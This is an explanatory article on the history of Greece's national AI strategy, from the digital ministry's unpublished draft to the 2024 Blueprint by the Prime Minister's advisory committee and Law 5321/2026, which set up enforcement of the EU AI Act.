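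Generative AI came too late to explain the first missed date. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology widely known, in November 2022, fourteen months after the plan was supposedly ready. Generative AI better explains why nobody published the draft in 2023, when a text from 2021 would have looked out of date. In October 2023, the government said that the "exponential pace" of AI development had made a new committee necessary, according to the news report *Greece establishes AI advisory committee to create national strategy*. In the introduction to the Greek government's *Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (2024), the committee likewise presented its creation as a response to recent breakthroughs with speech, images, language and molecular structures. Those are documented reasons for appointing the committee, and it is reasonable to infer that they were also the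 reasons for dropping the ministry's draft.

Greece did not vote until May and June 2023. Pierrakakis left the ministry in late May, when a caretaker government took office between the two votes. After the second vote, he became education minister and Dimitris Papastergiou took over digital governance. A new minister has little reason to launch a predecessor's two-year-old text, but Pierrakakis himself did not publish the strategy in the almost 20 months between his announcement and his departure, when the government and Prime Minister stayed the same.

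That leaves the last months of 2021 and most of 2022 largely unexplained. The draft may have been less finished than the minister suggested. Other ministries may have objected, which is plausible because Pierrakakis did not control research policy or the police, and a national strategy would have needed money and pilot projects from departments he did not run. Or publication may have mattered less to him than the next set of digital services, but there is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

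## The Prime Minister's committee takes over, 2023–2026

On 19 October 2023, just over two years after Pierrakakis had said the ministry's draft strategy was ready, the Prime Minister's press office announced a High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Greek Reporter published the main points of the announcement and the names of the eleven members. The press office wanted the committee to prepare the country for the effects of AI's "geometric progress". In the quoted passages, the press office does not mention that a ministry had already been working on a strategy for three years.

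The committee was to recommend policies and outline guidelines for long-term planning of a national strategy. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *High Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the Prime Minister as the responsible organisation and lists some narrower tasks: finding areas where Greece had a competitive advantage, suggesting how to combine ethical and legal rules with innovation, and contributing Greek positions to the European debate on regulation. The committee had little time for the last task because EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

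### Who sat on it

Constantinos Daskalakis, an MIT computer scientist known for work on computation and game theory, chaired the committee. Three other members worked mainly on computing: Vangelis Karkaletsis of the research centre Demokritos, Timos Sellis of the Archimedes research unit, and Ioannis Pittas of the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, who left in April 2024. Kimon Drakopoulos, a business professor in California, had been chief data scientist of the Greek COVID-19 taskforce and advised the Prime Minister. Andreas Stavropoulos was a venture capital investor.

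The other five came from outside technology and business. Vasso Kindi and John Tasioulas are philosophers, Charalampos Tsekeris studies the sociology of the internet, and George Pagoulatos was Greece's ambassador to the OECD. Fereniki Panagopoulou, a constitutional lawyer, had spent eight years as a legal auditor at the Hellenic Data Protection Authority. The list includes no trade unionist or digital ministry official.

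The ministry did not name the members of its earlier expert committee, so it is impossible to check whether anyone served on both committees. But *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation*, the new committee's report by Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, gives every author's affiliation, so readers can see possible conflicts of interest. The report recommended a large new AI research institute, and two of its authors, Daskalakis and Sellis, held senior posts at Archimedes. Stavropoulos sat on the boards of AI companies while the committee was recommending support for AI start-ups. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and Greece has few AI experts without a stake in Greek AI.

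The Special Secretariat of Foresight, the government's long-term planning office, helped the committee produce the report. Accenture's Greek branch provided technical and operational support free of charge. The ministry had used Accenture's $195 billion estimate in 2020.

### How the committee worked

The committee split into four groups, covering business, education and research, regulation, and the state. Each group met weekly from late October 2023. The committee interviewed more than 20 government officials, more than 30 start-up founders and representatives of large companies, and at least ten researchers. It also held more than 20 meetings with representatives of other European governments.

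Its small survey of the AI industry asked 21 start-ups, based in Greece or with Greek founders, to rate seven factors that influence AI activity, first internationally and then in Greece. Skilled staff scored highest on both lists, at 3.7 internationally and 2.5 in Greece. The other six factors, which included funding, data and computing power, scored between 1.4 and 1.9 in Greece. These ratings are evidence of what founders want, but they don't measure whether the public would get good value from paying for it.

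SEV, the employers' federation that had complained in 2020 about the lack of structured consultation, helped organise two workshops with large companies. One of the committee's principles was that AI governance should reflect the views of everyone affected, "including citizens", but the committee does not list trade unions or digital rights groups among those it interviewed, and its chapter on method describes no open public consultation. It credits 30 contributors without giving their affiliations, so some may have come from such groups.

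Neither the introduction nor the chapter on method mentions the ministry's draft strategy. The committee named work by SEV, two public research centres and Google among the Greek studies it reviewed. The list is not exhaustive, so the committee may still have read the draft.

### Eight principles and six programmes

The committee's eight principles are respect for human dignity, human flourishing, pluralism, participation, transparency, oversight, adaptability and international cooperation. Most would fit any European strategy, but on human flourishing the committee wrote that AI should not be seen as a way to replace human work solely to cut costs.

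Under the heading of pluralism, the committee accepted that human rights, prosperity, safety and national security can conflict, and asked policymakers to resolve those conflicts. It did not rank the four, so whoever applies the principles must decide which takes priority.

It then proposed six flagship programmes:

- Greece would become a model for managing public data. New government units would catalogue the state's datasets, set rules for access and coordinate AI projects.
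- A new AI Center of Excellence would combine a graduate school with a research centre, with its own legislation and a substantial endowment.
- An online platform would offer AI courses and host competitions. Authors of teaching material would earn money according to how much people used it.
- The state would help AI companies to grow, partly by competing for EU support for an "AI Factory", a centre that gives start-ups access to computing power, data and advice.
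- A Greek "data space" would collect good material on the language and culture for training AI models.
- Greece would host a global forum on AI ethics and an observatory to track AI's effects on democracy around the world.

The language programme addresses a problem the ministry could hardly have foreseen in 2020. Developers train large language models mostly on internet text, much of it in English, and the committee reported that the leading commercial models performed significantly worse in Greek. A model may also learn about Greece mainly from foreign sources. Better Greek texts would help with both problems if their owners agreed to license them.

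The ethics forum is harder to assess. The committee based its case on Greece's philosophical heritage, which may attract participants but gives the forum no influence over the companies and governments that build the most powerful systems.

### Compared with the 2020 plan

The ministry's draft is unavailable, so the only possible comparison is with the AI section of the Digital Transformation Bible, a much shorter text.

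| Subject | Ministry, 2020 | Advisory Committee, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Eight specific projects, half of them for enforcement | Proposals for eight areas, including health, defence, justice and tax |
| Skills | Training scientists and retraining workers | AI lessons from primary school, an online platform, easier visas for foreign experts |
| Ethics | Left mainly to the future strategy | Eight principles and a global forum |
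| Research | A network of centres of excellence | One graduate school and research centre |
| Risk | Personal data, bias and effects that are hard to predict | Also inequality, social division and damage to democracy |
| Money | No AI budget | No costs for the six flagships |
| Deadlines | "Short-term" or "medium-term" | No dates for the six flagships |

Much of the ministry's text carried over into the committee's. Both treat public data and the national supercomputer as Greece's main assets, and both discuss justice and tax. The ministry had advised officials to identify a problem before choosing a technology. The committee's guidelines for AI projects begin with the same advice, to make sure that the solution "truly needs AI".

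The committee's main addition was an industrial policy. The ministry had written chiefly about how the state might use AI, and only briefly about companies. The committee wanted to attract foreign laboratories and bring Greek scientists home. It proposed simpler tax breaks for people who relocate, and changes to military service, because it thought service discouraged skilled Greeks abroad from returning. It called Greece "a relative latecomer" and looked for fields, such as shipping and culture, in which the country might still get ahead.

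This ambition made the committee less cautious than the ministry, which in 2020 had wanted the first pilots to avoid any risk to personal data. The committee proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test products under a regulator's supervision, and "safe harbors", which would protect developers from liability for real-world tests under certain conditions. The fields it suggested included migration and border control. It also said Greece could offer companies border-control data, subject to privacy and access rules.

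There is a reasonable case for sandboxes, since a supervised trial is better than a purchase like the police's 2019 Smart Policing contract. But asylum seekers are in no position to refuse a test, and a safe harbour could leave them with less protection if the system made a mistake. A cautious government would try out a liability exemption on most other groups before asylum seekers.

In its introduction, the committee does not discuss the risk that advanced systems could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The ministry did not discuss these risks in its 2020 text either, but they were attracting far more attention by 2024.

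The missing costs and dates are the more practical weakness. The OECD reported that the programmes would rely on national, European and private money, which identifies possible funders but does not commit any of them. The committee had made no more progress on this than the ministry had.

### Did Greece adopt a strategy?

The US Commerce Department has described Greece's AI strategy as formally adopted, but the OECD more cautiously called the Blueprint "the first phase of establishing a national AI strategy". Formal adoption commits a government to a strategy, whereas a committee's report is only advice.

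The committee's wording supports both readings. It referred in some places to a "proposed national strategy" and in others to "our AI strategy". The official web summary, also called *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (2024), similarly describes principles that "should guide a national strategy" and, a few lines later, explains how "the strategy" was drawn up.

A formal act, like the July 2021 ministerial decision on the Digital Transformation Bible, would settle the matter, but none has come to light for the Blueprint. The OECD wrote that Greece had "officially published" the Blueprint, which is not the same as issuing such a decision.

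The best evidence for adoption is the AI law of July 2026, which requires a national observatory to monitor how Greece carries out its "National Strategy for AI". But that article does not give the strategy's title or date, and the 2022 law had also referred to a national strategy when none was public. A reference in a Greek statute therefore does not prove that a strategy has been adopted.

The OECD's description fits the evidence better. The Blueprint is official advice that the government has published and partly acted on. Ministers may well treat it as the strategy, but until someone finds a decision adopting it, it is safer not to call it formally adopted.

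The uncertainty also shows that the Prime Minister's office had only partly replaced the ministry. It had taken over the drafting, but its committee had no staff or powers to carry out the plan. The OECD found that the Ministry of Digital Governance was still responsible for coordination and was also running AI projects under the Digital Transformation Bible. The 2026–2030 edition of the Bible has a chapter on AI, so the ministry also continued to write AI policy.

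### What the government has built

The AI Factory is the flagship project that has gone furthest. Greece won EU backing for Pharos, one of the first seven AI Factories, which has a budget of €30 million. Pharos is meant to serve researchers, companies and public bodies working on health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability, and to use Daedalus, a new €42 million supercomputer. The OECD dates the start of Pharos to 2024. The Blueprint came out only in November of that year, so preparations almost certainly began before then. A 2025 law turned Pharos into a company owned by the digital ministry and the fund that holds state assets.

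The data programme has also made some progress. By July 2026, the ministry had a Special Secretariat for Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance, which looks much like the coordinating unit the committee had asked for, and public bodies had officers responsible for the use of their data.

Progress on the other proposals is less visible. The OECD listed the research institute and the education platform as planned but gave no starting date or budget for either. Greece had joined two European projects to make open language models work better in Greek. These projects serve the same purpose as the proposed data space but are separate from it.

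### The AI law of 2026

The EU AI Act applies directly in Greece, but each member state has to decide who enforces it. The Greek government opened a public consultation on a bill on enforcement in June 2026. Naftemporiki's *Papastergiou* (2026) reported that Dimitris Papastergiou, Pierrakakis's successor as digital minister, was presenting the bill by 6 July. It went through four committee sittings between 9 and 15 July, and the Hellenic Parliament passed it on 16 July. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's guide to the relevant legislation, *Artificial intelligence*, lists it as Law 5321/2026.

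Parliament had a week to consider a bill that also dealt with the land registry, civil registration and the Thessaloniki trade fair. The bill had 49 articles when it left committee and 58 when it passed. The numbering of the 26 articles on AI did not change, so the late additions seem to have been to the unrelated parts.

The committee had foreseen a national AI supervisory authority, according to the OECD. Parliament gave most of that role to an existing body, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority. It now supervises:

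- practices that the EU bans outright;
- the high-risk uses that the EU lists by field, such as policing, migration and hiring;
- systems that must disclose their use of AI, such as those that produce deepfakes.

Regulators of particular products, such as machinery, supervise the AI in those products. Anyone can complain through a single system at the data protection authority. A product regulator that receives a complaint has 30 days to decide whether the case belongs to it and 60 days to assess the case and set a timetable. If the regulator misses the second deadline, the data protection authority can give it ten more days and then take over the case. Regulators can fine public bodies as well as companies, and must publish the names of those they punish.

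The authority will also assess high-risk systems for the police, migration and asylum services before those systems go into use, and must then supervise the ones it approves. The law requires it to keep the two activities separate, but the same institution would have to admit its own mistake if a system it had approved turned out to be unlawful. The authority will also need staff for this work. Homo Digitalis had asked for more money and staff for it in 2020, and one of the law's stated aims is to make it easier for the authority to recruit staff.

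The telecommunications regulator will run a sandbox, as the committee had proposed. None of the headings of the articles on AI mentions safe harbours. For high-risk tests outside the sandbox, Parliament chose the stricter option of requiring developers to get express written permission, so a regulator's silence after 30 days does not count as approval.

### What changed from the 2022 law

The new law amends Law 4961/2022. In its explanatory memorandum, the Greek government argued that the existing rules on the subject, Articles 3 to 14 of the older law, no longer fully met the needs created by the EU AI Act. The government had also studied how Germany, the Netherlands and Spain were applying the Act.

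The clearest change in the new law is that every public body must report an AI system to a single register at the digital ministry before using it. The 2022 law had required each body to keep its own register. The new entries must cover the system's purpose and data, the decisions it supports, its risk category under EU law, and the dangers it poses to particular groups, such as disabled people. This should let the ministry find, for example, every public body that uses AI to choose whom to inspect. The article on the register does not specify whether the public can consult it, a notable omission because the 2022 law required public bodies to publish basic information about their systems.

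Parliament also established the AI observatory, for the second time. One article of the new law provides for strengthening the observatory's operation and another for setting it up, so it is unclear whether the first one ever operated. The observatory must publish its reports, but it will struggle to measure the strategy's progress because the main programmes have no published costs or dates.

Later in July 2026, an EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's most demanding rules, the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. Greece therefore had its supervisors in place well before they could enforce those duties.

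### Pierrakakis after the digital ministry

Pierrakakis had no formal responsibility for the new strategy, and his name does not appear in the Blueprint's credits. He was education minister from June 2023 until March 2025, when he became minister of economy and finance. In December 2025, euro area finance ministers elected him president of the Eurogroup, where they coordinate economic policy.

His new posts still gave him some influence over AI policy. Much of what the committee proposed, from AI lessons in primary schools to new master's degrees, fell within the education ministry's remit while he ran it. The committee also welcomed one of his main projects there, legislation to help Greek universities work with foreign ones. As finance minister, he represented the state as owner of the fund that holds shares in Pharos.
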